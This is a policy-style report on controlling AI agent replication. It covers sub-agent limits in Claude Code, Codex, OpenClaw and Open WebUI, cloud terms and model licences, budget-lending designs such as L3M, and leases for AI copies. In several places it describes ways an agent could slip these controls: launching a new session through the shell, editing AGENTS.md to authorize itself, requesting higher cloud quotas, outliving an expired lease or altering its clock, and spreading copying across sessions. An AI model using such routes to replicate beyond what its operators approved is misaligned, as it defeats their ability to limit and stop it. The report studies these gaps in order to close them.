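*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the software that turns a model's outputs into actions the "harness", and notes that it can include checkpoints where a human must approve an action. Limits on sub-agents are also part of this software, so the same model can have very different permissions to replicate in different products.

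Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw show the range of agent settings. The first two come from the companies that train the models, while OpenClaw is open-source software. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists its default limits. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists the default limits for Codex in June 2026, but OpenAI's September documentation differs.

| Product | Sub-agents at one time | Layers of sub-agents |
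|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20 per session | 3 |
| Codex, June 2026 | 6 | 1 |
| Codex, September 2026 | Chosen by Codex unless the user sets a number | No setting listed |
| OpenClaw | 5 active for each agent session | 5 |

**Claude Code** blocks attempts to start another sub-agent while 20 are running, and returns an error with an instruction not to retry. At the third layer, it withholds the tool for starting sub-agents from all agents except forks (described below), which get an error if they use it. Withholding the tool suits the red lines better than telling an agent not to use it, because the red lines cover what a system is able to do.

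Anthropic documents several gaps in the limit of 20. It applies to sub-agents running at the same time, and there is no limit on how many Claude can start in a session. If each ran for a minute, Claude could run 1,200 sub-agents an hour without exceeding the limit. Sessions that use a setting called ultracode are exempt. Claude can also resume a finished sub-agent without a check against the limit, so the number running can exceed 20. Some other features, such as agent teams, have separate limits on the agents they start.

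The limit also applies only to sub-agents that Claude starts with one tool. Claude Code can run commands on the user's computer, including the one that starts Claude Code. An agent could presumably get around the limit by using that command to start a new session with 20 places of its own, unless its permissions prevented this.

Companies that want more control than a numerical limit provides can add their own check. Claude Code can run a script before an agent uses a tool and block the action if it fails the script's check. In Anthropic's example, the script stops a sub-agent from changing a database. A company could presumably attach a similar script to the tool that starts sub-agents, to block any that fall outside its rules. This would be a modest, already available version of the interlock that Blycha and colleagues propose.

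In June 2026, Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked for them. By September, OpenAI also allowed instructions in a project's files to authorize them. One such file is AGENTS.md, a text file of guidance for any agent working on the project. If one engineer writes there that Codex should use a separate sub-agent for each part of a review, Codex may do so for everyone who works on the project, including people who have never read the file. The instruction is a standing authorization written in plain English, and an agent that can edit the file can add such an authorization itself.

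ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's related product for other kinds of work, also starts sub-agents only on request at most settings. At its highest setting, Ultra, it may start them without a request if working in parallel would help. Choosing Ultra therefore grants permission to replicate, although a user could easily mistake it for a quality setting.

The published default of six sub-agents has also disappeared. A user who doesn't set a number now authorizes however many sub-agents Codex chooses, and OpenAI's page doesn't give that number.

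Developers who build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface can grant much narrower permission. In an example from OpenAI, the developer's program requests a code review by three agents, one each for correctness, security and missing tests, and the same request limits simultaneous sub-agents to three. The limit matches the stated task, and the permission covers one request. This is close to per-copy approval, at least if a person sends the request. If a program sends it each time someone submits new code, the developer has created a standing authorization.

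OpenClaw's maker limits what users can authorize. Users can lower the limit of five layers but can't raise it, and they can allow at most 20 active sub-agents per session. Claude Code, by contrast, accepts any positive whole number as its limit on simultaneous sub-agents. OpenClaw's defaults are still generous, since an agent may have five sub-agents, each of which may have five of its own, and the total depends on how many layers do this. OpenClaw users can also set a time limit on each sub-agent's run.

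An autoscaler can raise a product's effective limits without anyone editing them. Open WebUI, software that organizations can use to run their own chat service, counts sub-agents separately in each server process. If the limit is 4 and the service has 10 processes, up to 40 sub-agents can run at once. If an autoscaler increases the processes to 50, the total rises to 200. Different people may configure the limit and the autoscaler, one without knowing that the autoscaler exists and the other without knowing that the service has sub-agents.

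Open WebUI also treats an empty field or a zero as no limit at all. Someone who types 0 to forbid sub-agents has authorized any number of them. (The way to forbid them is a separate switch.)

### Capacity, cost or a decision about replication

The makers mostly explain these settings in terms of capacity and money. The stated aim of Kubernetes's autoscaler is to match capacity to demand. Anthropic recommends sub-agents to keep long outputs out of the main conversation and to save money by giving simple work to cheaper models. In June, OpenAI advised users to keep to one layer of sub-agents because deeper nesting could use more tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), cause delays and strain the user's computer. It also mentioned predictability, the only one of these reasons that has much to do with the fears behind a red line.

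An engineer's approval of 50 instances should be judged by what she knew she was permitting, which the number alone doesn't show. A town that approves a factory for the tax revenue has still approved the factory, because it knew what it was approving. But an engineer may approve 50 instances to improve response times without knowing that agents could produce the load, or that a colleague would turn the program into an agent three months later.

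If the person who set the number would have chosen the same one for a program that resizes photos, the setting probably records a judgment about capacity. The autoscaler works the same way for an AI service as for a photo resizer. In the sample Kubernetes file, only the name "php-apache" identifies the program. If someone replaces it with the name of an AI service and changes nothing else, the file becomes a standing authorization for more instances of that service.

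A limit on layers is better evidence, because anyone who sets one must have had agents in mind. A program that resizes photos doesn't start other photo resizers. A user who raises Claude Code's limit from three layers to five has decided to let sub-agents in the third and fourth layers start others. She knew that agents would start other agents, even if she only wanted to finish a job faster.

Limits on number usually don't distinguish copies from other helpers. In Claude Code, forks and ordinary sub-agents share the same 20 places. A fork is a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation, instructions, tools and model, which makes it about as close to a copy of a running agent as current products come. An ordinary sub-agent starts without the conversation but uses the same model by default, though the user can give it a weaker one. Under the Beijing wording, a fork looks like a copy, an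 ordinary sub-agent on the same model looks like a system of similar ability, and one on a weaker model may not count as either.

By default, Anthropic lets Claude start a fork on its own, though a fork can't start another fork. A user can forbid forks but keep other sub-agents by adding one line to her settings. That line is probably the clearest decision about AI replication that a user can record in any of these products.

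The engineer could easily make her own intention just as clear by adding a comment to the configuration file, since these files generally allow comments that the software ignores. Next to the maximum, she could note that the program is an AI agent, that its own sub-agents can add to the load, and that she accepts up to 50 instances on that basis. A reviewer could then check her claims, and an investigator could tell what she had approved. The comment wouldn't stop a fifty-first instance any better than the number does, and whether it would satisfy a ban would still depend on how the ban defines approval.

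Many users of agent products never open the settings. In that case, only people at Anthropic chose the limit of 20 sub-agents, and they know nothing about the user's task. The user may never have heard of the limit. If she authorized those sub-agents at all, she probably did so when she accepted the product's terms.

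## What do terms of service and model licences authorize?

A company that runs an AI service has usually accepted a cloud provider's agreement for the machines, an AI developer's terms for the model, and perhaps a licence for weights it has downloaded. These documents are mostly about payment, abuse and ownership, and even the clauses closest to the subject of replication neither give an AI system permission to copy itself nor plainly forbid it. If any of them did authorize replication, what the engineer meant when she typed 50 would matter less.

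### What customers agree to

The *Customer Agreement* for AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, lets customers use its services as long as they pay and follow its rules. It contains nothing about AI, automatic scaling or replication. When the engineer's autoscaler rents machines at night, it relies on the same general permission as a person who rents one by hand.

An AWS customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", unless AWS's own breach caused it. The clause mentions the customer's "agents", which presumably means people and companies that act for the customer, but it also covers what AI agents do because it applies to all activity under the account. If a customer's AI agent rents 40 machines that nobody wanted, the customer must pay for them.

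AWS also forbids customers from deliberately getting around fees or quotas. Its service terms require customers to give accurate information when they request a higher limit. Neither rule requires a human to make the request. An agent could request a limit of 500 instances, truthfully explain that it wants to run more copies of itself, and comply with both rules.

The *Acceptable Use Policy* of AWS (2021) has six prohibitions, including rules against fraud, spam, incitement to violence, and attacks on computers and networks. None concerns self-replicating software, AI agents or the automatic creation of resources. A computer worm that breaks into strangers' machines would violate the rule on attacks, but a program that fills the customer's own account with copies of itself would not, as long as it doesn't disrupt anyone else's service.

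In its *Responsible AI Policy*, AWS (2025) forbids customers to have its AI services perform a lethal function in a weapon "without human authorization or control". AWS hasn't applied this kind of rule to copying.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (version dated 12 November 2026) has rules for all users that ban automated account creation, the use of several accounts to avoid detection, malware, and tools for managing botnets (networks of hijacked computers). An agent that opened new accounts to run more copies of itself would violate the rule on account creation, and one that spread by breaking into other machines would violate several rules. But none of the rules for all users covers copies that an agent makes inside its operator's own account. Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) lists examples of forbidden uses of agents, such as overwhelming servers with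 traffic. The list doesn't include copying, but Anthropic calls it non-exhaustive and plans to add to it.

For some activities other than replication, Anthropic already requires either approval of each act or limits set in advance. If a customer uses Claude for medical diagnosis, a qualified person must review each recommendation before a patient relies on it. If Claude controls dangerous equipment, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and something independent of the model's output must enforce limits on speed, force or operating area, but nobody has to approve each movement. A rule for replication could easily follow the equipment example. Requiring independent enforcement would also rule out limits that the agent can edit.

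### Capacity, copyright and replication

If the company downloads an open model and runs it on machines rented from AWS, it needs AWS's permission to use the machines and the copyright owner's permission to copy the weights. AWS treats these permissions separately and requires customers to guarantee that they or their licensors own the rights to whatever they upload, including disk images. A customer that runs another company's model through Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, may also have to accept the seller's licence, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

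Neither permission authorizes the AI system to replicate. AWS has agreed to let the company use its machines, and the copyright owner has agreed not to sue over copying. Neither has considered whether there should be more copies of this system. Someone who rents a van and buys a crate of fireworks has the consent of the rental company and the seller, but may still need a licence to carry the fireworks through a city. The licence requirement is meant to protect people who had no part in either deal, and a ban on unauthorized replication would have the same purpose.

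An agent can also replicate without its operator copying any weights. When Claude Code starts a sub-agent, the user's computer sends more requests to a model running in somebody else's data centre. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* permits business customers to use the services but not to duplicate them, and grants no intellectual property rights by implication. Starting a sub-agent is further use of the services. Its authorization doesn't come from a copyright licence, because the operator never needed one.

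Anthropic also forbids customers to train AI models on Claude's outputs without its prior authorization. This rule protects Anthropic's business, though it slightly resembles the part of the Beijing line about new systems of similar ability. Anthropic could let a customer train a rival model for a fee, but that permission would not determine whether Claude may help create systems like itself.

### Does a customer who accepts automatic scaling accept the copies?

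However, a company that switches on automatic scaling has arguably agreed to the new instances, because it knows it will get them, wants them and pays for each one. AWS's agreement supports this argument, since it counts a customer as having taken any action that the customer permits another person or entity to take.

This works well for the engineer's 20 instances, if customers caused the load. She knew the program, the range and roughly the price. On the middle reading of a ban, where advance permission counts if it has stated limits, she authorized the instances. But that authorization comes from her setting. The contract adds nothing to it, because the company would have accepted the same agreement if she had typed 5 or 5,000.

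The argument is much weaker when an AI agent starts the copies. The clause on permitted actions covers persons and entities, and it's doubtful that an AI agent is either. The broader clause on account activity covers whatever the agent does, but it would also cover 1,000 instances that a thief started with a stolen key, so it can't prove authorization.

It's also unclear who would have given the authorization. AWS's agreement takes effect when someone clicks "I Accept" or first uses the services, whichever comes earlier. That person may have been a purchasing manager who left the company before it had any AI agents.

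The terms can also change afterwards. AWS may revise the agreement by posting a new version on its website, and most customers accept it by continuing to use the services. An autoscaler keeps using the services overnight, so a company could accept new terms while no one there is working. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026) lists four revisions between January and June 2026, mostly about postal addresses and which Amazon subsidiary signs the contract. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, has since recorded a version dated 14 August. Anthropic gives its business customers 30 days after posting new terms, unless a change in the law prompted them.

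Revisions like these are harmless when they concern an address. But if such a document contained permission to replicate, the provider could raise a limit from 50 copies to 5,000 by editing a web page, without anyone on the customer's side making a decision. That is very hard to reconcile with "explicit human authorization".

A general clause about use of the services neither names the AI system nor states limits. A contract that did both, like the written instrument Blycha and colleagues propose, could still contain a proper authorization.

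### Open-weight licences

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Some use Apache 2.0, a general software licence, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models in 2025. Under Apache 2.0, each contributor grants "you" a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright licence to reproduce, modify and distribute the work.

The Apache 2.0 licence grants a permission to copy as broad as any discussed so far, with no limit on number, duration, location or purpose. A developer who has released weights under it can't revoke that permission, whereas an operator who tells an agent to copy itself whenever useful can later withdraw the instruction.

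Other model licences are narrower. Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License (2024) also allows copying worldwide and free of charge, but users must follow an acceptable use policy, and Meta may terminate the licence of anyone who breaches its terms. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs a separate licence. This limit is based on the number of users rather than the number of running instances, so a small company could run a million instances without reaching it.

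Apache 2.0 grants rights to "you", defined as an individual or legal entity that exercises the permissions. A model is neither, so the licence may not clearly cover copying that the model itself starts. This hardly matters in ordinary cases. If an operator lets her agent start eight copies, she is presumably the one who exercises the permission, just as she would be if her backup program copied the model file every night.

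If an agent copies its openly licensed weights to a rented machine against the operator's wishes, the copying may infringe copyright, because the operator didn't exercise the licence's permission and the agent can't hold a licence itself. But a developer that has already let anyone copy the weights has little reason to sue, and it isn't obvious whom it would sue. Copyright would therefore do almost nothing to stop the kind of replication that people worry about most.

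Lawyers dispute whether copyright protects model weights, since a training process, not a human author, sets the numbers. If it doesn't, copyright wouldn't stop anyone who has the file from copying it, though a contract may still bind those who agreed to one. The lack of copyright protection would not change the case for or against letting an AI system replicate.

A developer that publishes weights accepts that strangers will make more copies than it can count, but it hasn't decided whether any of the resulting systems may copy themselves. In practice, each person who downloads the weights decides that, so a ban meant to cover open-weight models must specify whose authorization counts.

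### What the end of a licence changes

When Meta terminates a Llama 3.1 licence, the former licensee must stop using the model and delete it. Meta cannot inspect the licensee's disks, so deletion depends on the licensee's honesty or on a lawsuit. Apache 2.0 has no termination provision for its copyright licence. Only its patent licence can end, if the licensee files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent.

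The GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used free software licence, is a useful example even though few developers use it for model weights. A person who breaks its conditions automatically loses her rights under it, but anyone who received a copy from her keeps his own rights as long as he follows the licence.

Applied to AI replication, that rule would be a bad default. Suppose an agent has started eight copies and its operator then ends its permission because it has misbehaved. Under a rule like the GPL's, the eight copies could carry on and perhaps make more. They aren't innocent third parties who relied on a licence. They are probably the same system with the same fault. An authorization to replicate should make the copies' permission depend on the parent's, which is the reverse of the GPL's arrangement. (What to do with the copies themselves is a separate matter.)

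Under version 3 of the GPL, someone who violates the licence gets her rights back provisionally once she stops. Her rights become permanent if the copyright holder doesn't notify her of the violation within 60 days after that. A first-time violator who receives a notice keeps her rights if she fixes the problem within 30 days of receiving it. An authorization for AI copies could do the same with much shorter periods. A company allowed to run fifty processes that accidentally started another might have an hour to stop it before losing permission for the original fifty. Without such a grace period, people may hesitate to report small mistakes.

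Cloud contracts leave stored copies behind too. AWS can end the agreement without giving a reason on 30 days' notice, and after that it normally leaves the customer's content on its systems for another 30 days so that the customer can retrieve it. AWS's definition of content includes disk images. A stored copy of an agent can therefore outlast the contract by a month, with AWS's consent. (The 30 days don't apply if AWS ends the contract for cause, for example because the customer's use is a security risk that it can't remedy.)

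Customers of a hosted model have no weights to delete, so when Anthropic ends its commercial terms with a customer, the customer loses access. Each side must still destroy the other's confidential information on request, except for copies in automated backup systems. A duty to delete AI copies would also have to address backups, but an exception for them would be harder to defend because someone could start an agent from a backup.

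### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models for customers worldwide. Mythos 5 was its most advanced model and unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Fable 5, a more restricted general-purpose version, had been released only a few days earlier. According to Solicitors Journal (2026), Anthropic was reportedly responding to a US export control directive to limit both models to US nationals, even among its own staff. The article covered the situation as of 15 June, when the exact security concern was still unclear and a quick resolution seemed possible.

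As reported, the directive didn't require Anthropic to cut off American customers, but Anthropic did so, presumably because it couldn't sort its customers by nationality overnight. Its commercial terms permitted this, because they let Anthropic suspend any part of its services if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from providing them. Anthropic promises only to make reasonable efforts to give notice, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

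If the engineer's service had relied on Fable 5, her autoscaler would have kept starting server processes whenever the load rose, but each new process would have sent its requests to a model that was no longer available. Her authorization for 10 to 50 instances would still have been in force, but it would have been useless. Nobody would have needed to find her servers or persuade her to change a setting.

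Anthropic could do this because its customers had never held the weights. Solicitors Journal contrasts the case with the US government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict the export of strong encryption, which failed because encryption software was freely available around the world. Frontier models differ, at least for now, because the developer controls access to them and they usually need data-centre hardware. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights under Apache 2.0, it could have taken down its own download page on 12 June but done very little about the copies people already had.

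Central control has limits. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that AWS and Google host and manage the versions of its models that they sell on their own platforms, so Anthropic would presumably need their help to stop a model there. Blocking access also doesn't delete anything. The directive apparently allowed Anthropic's American staff to keep using the models, and if they could, Anthropic must have kept the weights. Customers also kept any notes and saved states that their agents had stored on the customers' machines.

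An agent might use those notes to resume its work on a different model. Solicitors Journal advises companies to design their systems so that another model can take over, because most vendors' standard terms place the risk of such a shutdown on the customer. The customer often has to go on paying even when a government order excuses the vendor from providing the service. This is sound business advice, but a company that follows it will have agents that keep running, and perhaps replicating, after one developer has cut them off.

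## Should an authorization limit how many copies are made and how long it lasts?

The engineer's setting has no end date, and it allows any number of instances over a year as long as no more than 50 run at once. A permission meant to satisfy a ban on unauthorized replication should limit both the number of copies and how long the permission lasts, but a single number and a single date usually leave large gaps.

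### Four kinds of numerical limit

| What the limit counts | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| Copies running at once | Any number of copies over time, and any number of stored copies |
| Copies ever made | All of them running together, with no end |
| Generations of copies | Any number of copies in each generation |
| Total computing or money | Any number of copies that use very little of it |

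Suppose each agent may start five others, and copying stops after three generations. The first agent starts 5, those start 25, and those start 125. Counting the original, there are now 156 agents, although no agent has started more than five. Two more generations would bring the total to 3,906.

A limit of 100 agents at once would keep this tree from filling up, but it wouldn't cap the number of copies made in a day. If each copy finishes in 10 minutes and another takes its place, 144 copies a day use each of the 100 slots, for a total of 14,400.

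Whether 14,400 copies a day is too many depends on what the approver is worried about. If she fears that the copies could overwhelm somebody's servers, the number running at once is what matters. If she fears that any new copy might read a web page containing malicious instructions and follow them, the daily total matters. And if each copy leaves a saved state when it finishes, the company gains 14,400 stored copies a day, which a limit on running copies would not prevent.

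A limit on the total number of copies ever made closes this gap. A service meant to run indefinitely would eventually use up its allowance, so the limit works better per day or per task. It also treats a copy that runs for ten seconds the same as one that runs for a month, whereas a limit on computing or money distinguishes them. Such budgets often fail in practice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) cites earlier work that documents 63 cases in which deployed systems exceeded their budgets. A budget also does little to limit stored copies, because keeping another file uses very little computing or money.

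The coding agent with eight helpers could have all four limits: eight helpers at once, 40 over the whole task, one generation, and 2,000 model calls in total. Its operator can then work out the worst case before agreeing to it.

Models differ a lot in how many sub-agents they start when nothing stops them. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI agents, Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89% of its runs, with an average of 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in only 12–13% of theirs. The models that delegated most weren't the ones that gained most from the software they ran in, and *APEX-Accounting* attributes the heavy delegation to the models' preferences. If that holds for other kinds of work, operators could set fairly low limits on sub-agents without losing much.

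A system can also require tasks to shrink instead of capping the number of generations. In *LCM* (2026), a sub-agent that wants to start another must state which work it will hand over and which it will keep. Without such a rule, an agent could pass its whole task to an identical agent, which could do the same, and so on without any work getting done. Because every handover leaves a smaller task, the chain has to end, and no runaway delegation occurred in the evaluation. But the approver can't tell in advance where the chain will end, so she can't calculate the maximum number of copies. An agent could also satisfy the rule by keeping something trivial, such as writing the title.

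### Making descendants share a limit

Numerical limits fail if every copy starts with a fresh allowance. Suppose an agent may make 1,000 model calls. If a copy's allowance only has to be no larger than its parent's, the agent can start five copies with 1,000 calls each, and they can do the same. If the parent must instead give up whatever it passes on, the agent and all its descendants have 1,000 calls in total, however many copies are made.

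Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, use the first rule for permissions and the second for computing. L3M is software from Amazon researchers for running groups of AI agents. A person decides the first agent's permissions and can give it a budget, called fuel, which the software counts in model calls. An agent then starts a child as follows:

1. The agent asks for a child with certain permissions and a certain amount of fuel.
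2. The software looks up the agent's own permissions in a record that the agent isn't supposed to be able to change.
3. If the request includes a permission that the agent lacks, the software refuses the whole request. It doesn't trim it to fit.
4. If the agent wants to lend more fuel than it has left, the software refuses that as well.
5. Otherwise the child starts, with fuel from its parent's budget.
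6. When the software retires the child, the loan goes back to the parent.

For example, an agent with 1,000 calls could lend 300 to each of three children and keep 100. It couldn't then start a fourth child with 200. If it and its descendants filled the tree of 156 agents, they would average between six and seven calls each.

Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. They proved that a new child's permissions lie within its parent's and that no agent can grant permissions to itself. They also proved that descendants of any generation stay within the first agent's permissions, apart from access to their ancestors' own branches and mail.

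Their proof about fuel covers less. It shows that in one batch of loans, the parent can't lend out and keep more than it had:

sum of the children's limits + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's limit

In a real run, agents lend fuel, get it back and lend it again. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the limit holds throughout such a run.

All these results also depend on things outside the proofs. L3M depends on the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, Git and the model provider working correctly. It also requires that nobody has given an agent unrestricted use of the command line, because such an agent could reach the record of permissions unless a review of the command stopped it. If a human later gives an agent more permissions, the theorem about descendants no longer applies. If nobody sets a fuel limit, only the provider's bill limits the agents. The experiments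 in *L3M* measured how many tasks agents completed, so they don't show whether the fuel rules hold up under attack.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* describes how taking back a loan can lead to overspending even when every loan obeys the rules. Suppose a parent lends 300 calls to a child, hears nothing, assumes that the child has failed, and takes the loan back. It then lends the same 300 calls to a replacement. If the first child was only slow and spends its calls after all, the family has spent 300 calls too many. One remedy is to hold back the doubtful amount until someone knows what the child did, and the paper's accounting scheme includes a category for quarantined budget. The paper also describes a problem with helpers that have two parents. If both parents pass on the same credit and the software adds the two amounts, it creates budget that nobody granted.

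*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) uses one budget pool for the whole tree. The recorded balance only falls, no matter which agent spends from it or how often a task is retried. Under its stated assumptions, this gives a proof for the entire run, which L3M doesn't yet have. However, every agent presumably needs access to the same up-to-date balance, which is harder when agents run in several places.

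*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) focuses on what each copy may do. Under its proposal, an agent that delegates part of its task may pass on only the permissions that part requires, and these must be a strict subset of its own. For example, if an agent that can read a customer database and send email starts a helper to count complaints, the helper would get only read access. L3M is looser because a child may receive all of its parent's permissions. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an agent may need a separate permission to pass permissions on, because an agent that can use a tool well may be a poor judge of who else should have it.

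This makes each generation less dangerous than the one before, but it doesn't limit how many agents a generation can contain. For example, an agent with ten permissions could start a thousand children with one permission each.

A system can combine both kinds of rule. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, sets six ceilings at the start of a session, including ceilings on depth, computing cost and irreversible effects. These ceilings can only fall along a chain of agents, and each child starts with its parent's spending counted against it. Muruaga tested the design on 99 chains of two to eight steps. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that spend money, has a default limit of five layers and takes each sub-agent's budget out of its parent's. It also requires a human to sign a certificate for every sub-agent, so its numerical limits supplement per-copy approval.

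### Ceilings on copies that become more capable

Limiting the number of copies may not be useful, because the same number can carry very different risks. Fifty copies of a system that can break into other companies' networks are more dangerous than fifty copies of a system that drafts emails.

Setting the limit in computing or money instead helps only a little. If a more capable model also needs more computing, a fixed budget allows fewer copies of it. But developers also make models more efficient, and then the same budget allows more. No unit means the same thing from one model to the next, which is a good reason for a permission to end when the model changes.

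Another reply is to count only the copies that can do serious harm. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, distinguishes copies in a sandbox, where outside controls prevent such harm, from copies with authority to do something irreversible. A coding agent could have 40 helpers working on throwaway copies of a program without network access, and let only one install the result on the company's servers. The other 39 use computing power, but they don't add to the risk if the sandbox holds.

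Suppose every agent with authority starts five sandboxed helpers. Some of the helpers then receive authority themselves and start five more each. Every agent with authority has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the tree can grow without limit, Wang's formulas give roughly these results:

| Share of helpers that receive authority | Authorized children per agent, on average | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
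|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 20% | 1 | 1.6% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 68% |

Each agent starts five helpers in every row, so a limit of five per agent wouldn't distinguish the rows. A line of authorized agents tends to die out if each agent has fewer than one authorized child on average. If the average is above one, the line may continue forever, in which case even a tiny risk per agent eventually leads to a catastrophe. Making every agent ten times safer would cut the risk in the first row to 0.002% but would hardly change the risk in the last row.

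A limit on generations rules out endless growth, but as Wang points out, it doesn't guarantee any particular level of risk. If all 156 agents in the earlier tree had authority, the chance of a catastrophe would still be about 1.5%.

Wang ran only synthetic studies, and the formulas assume that agents fail independently. Copies of one model probably don't, because they share its flaws. Wang acknowledges that a shared defect sets a minimum risk that remains even if each agent is made safer in other ways. Nobody can currently measure the chance that a real agent causes a catastrophe. The table is therefore a good reason to count authorized copies separately, but an operator can't use it to decide how many to allow.

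### Combining many small authorizations

Someone who may approve up to 50 instances per service can approve ten services, for a total of 500 instances. Each approval is within the limit, but nobody has decided to allow 500. The Corps of Engineers anticipated a similar problem when it barred builders from using the same nationwide permit twice on one project.

Many security designs don't address these limits. Muruaga's software compares each request with what has already happened in the session, so it can stop an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email from doing one after the other. But Muruaga assumes that an attacker can't operate across sessions, so the design isn't meant to handle an agent that divides its copying among twenty sessions. Tomašev and colleagues describe two related tricks. One party can create many agent identities that look unrelated (a Sybil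 attack) or split a forbidden goal into pieces that each look harmless.

The best reply is to give each approver a single limit that covers all the permissions they grant. If the engineer's limit is 200 instances, four services with 50 each would use it up. For a fifth service, she would have to reduce one of the others or ask someone with a higher limit. This applies L3M's lending rule to people. Eisenach and colleagues leave it to humans to decide how much the first agent gets, so their software wouldn't detect one person setting up ten such agents.

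An aggregate ceiling requires a register of every permission in force, and the register must handle simultaneous requests correctly. If two services request the last 50 places at the same moment, and the software checks both requests before recording either, it will approve both. Wang's scheme avoids this by approving a request and deducting it from the budget in a single step. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), Muruaga's result about forbidden combinations also depends on considering requests one at a time.

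Twenty engineers who can each approve up to 200 instances could still approve 4,000 between them, so the company needs a ceiling too. A company could get around its ceiling by setting up subsidiaries, and anyone determined enough can presumably get around any ceiling that depends on identities, unless a regulator checks who controls them. But many large totals probably arise unintentionally, because nobody added up the permissions, and aggregate ceilings would catch those. Tomašev and colleagues suggest writing permission rules as code, so that an organization can check the combined effect of many grants before putting them into use.

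### The life of the permission and the life of a copy

An end date can apply to the right to make copies or to the copies themselves. If the engineer's permission ends on 31 December, the autoscaler may not start an instance after midnight, but an instance that started at 11:59 pm could run for years unless it has its own end date. If a company limits each copy to 10 minutes but sets no end date for the permission, it could still be making copies in 2040.

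If an authorization sets both an expiry date and a maximum run time for each copy, the approver can work out when the last copy will stop. For example, if the authorization lasts 90 days and no copy may run for more than 24 hours, the last copy will stop by the end of day 91.

L3M can tie the life of a copy to its task. An agent can have no permission to start children, temporary permission or persistent permission. With temporary permission, it may start only children that the software retires as soon as the call that started them ends. Tomašev and colleagues would vary how long a permission lasts according to the stakes. They accept standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo, but in areas such as healthcare they want permission to last only as long as the immediate task, with a human's approval where appropriate.

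A time limit can also fail when there is a delay between a request and its effect. Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed operations can outlast the approvals they relied on, and that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent agent has changed its plan. Suppose an agent's permission ends at midnight, and at 11 pm it orders 40 copies to start at 2 am. If the software checks the permission only when the agent places the order, all 40 copies will start, so the software has to check again at 2 am.

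### Leases

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea to computing to solve a problem with shared files. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server to avoid fetching them each time. If someone changed a file on the server, local copies of it would be out of date.

Under their scheme, a workstation that fetches a file also gets a lease on it, for example for 10 seconds. During that time it can use its local copy without checking with the server, because the server won't allow changes to the file without the workstation's approval. After the lease expires, the workstation has to check again. If it crashes or loses its connection, the server can't get its approval, but only has to wait for the lease to run out before allowing a change.

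The same property would be useful for AI copies. If each copy has a 15-minute lease, the operator can end its permission by refusing the next renewal, without having to find the copy or get a message to it. If no child's lease may outlast its parent's, the same refusal also ends the permission of all the copy's descendants.

But Gray and Cheriton assume that machines follow the rules. A workstation that kept using its local copy after the lease expired would defeat the scheme. An AI copy could also keep running after its lease expired, so something else has to enforce the lease. For example, the model provider could reject an expired credential, or the cloud provider could shut down the machine. If the copy has its own weights and runs on a machine that nobody else controls, an expired lease won't stop it.

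Leases also depend on clocks. A workstation whose clock runs slow may treat its lease as valid after the server has let someone else change the file. An AI copy might have a slow clock, or be able to change its clock, so the service that enforces the lease should use its own.

Gray and Cheriton also calculated how long a lease should be. In their model, which they checked against a record of real file use, a workstation that reads files *R* times a second and has leases lasting *t* seconds contacts the server about once in every 1 + *Rt* reads. At the measured rate of 0.864 reads a second, a 10-second lease means contacting the server about once in 9.6 reads. The total load on the server was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire. The right lease length will be different for AI copies, but it's worth checking whether short leases add as little load for them.

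### How often to renew

For 1,000 copies that run all day, the choice looks like this:

| Each copy renews | Renewals per day | Longest time a withdrawn permission remains usable |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes | 288,000 | 5 minutes |
| Every 15 minutes | 96,000 | 15 minutes |
| Every hour | 24,000 | 1 hour |
| Every day | 1,000 | 24 hours |

On these figures, there is little reason to choose daily renewal. A company that discovers its agents are misbehaving might have to wait up to 24 hours for their authorization to expire, which is a very long time. Renewing more often would mean 96,000 renewals a day, but that is only slightly more than one a second, which an ordinary server should be able to handle.

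The better argument for long leases is that the renewal service may fail. If it goes down for 20 minutes, all 1,000 copies with 15-minute leases will stop. With daily leases that expire at evenly spread times, only about 14 would stop. One compromise is to give each copy a one-hour lease and have it try to renew every 15 minutes. The copies then survive any failure of up to 45 minutes, but a copy may be able to use a withdrawn permission for up to an hour.

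Gray and Cheriton also considered early renewal, and noticed that idle workstations would keep renewing leases on files that nobody was using. An idle AI copy could also renew its lease forever unless renewals were capped. For example, a copy with 15-minute leases that may renew 31 times has to stop within eight hours.

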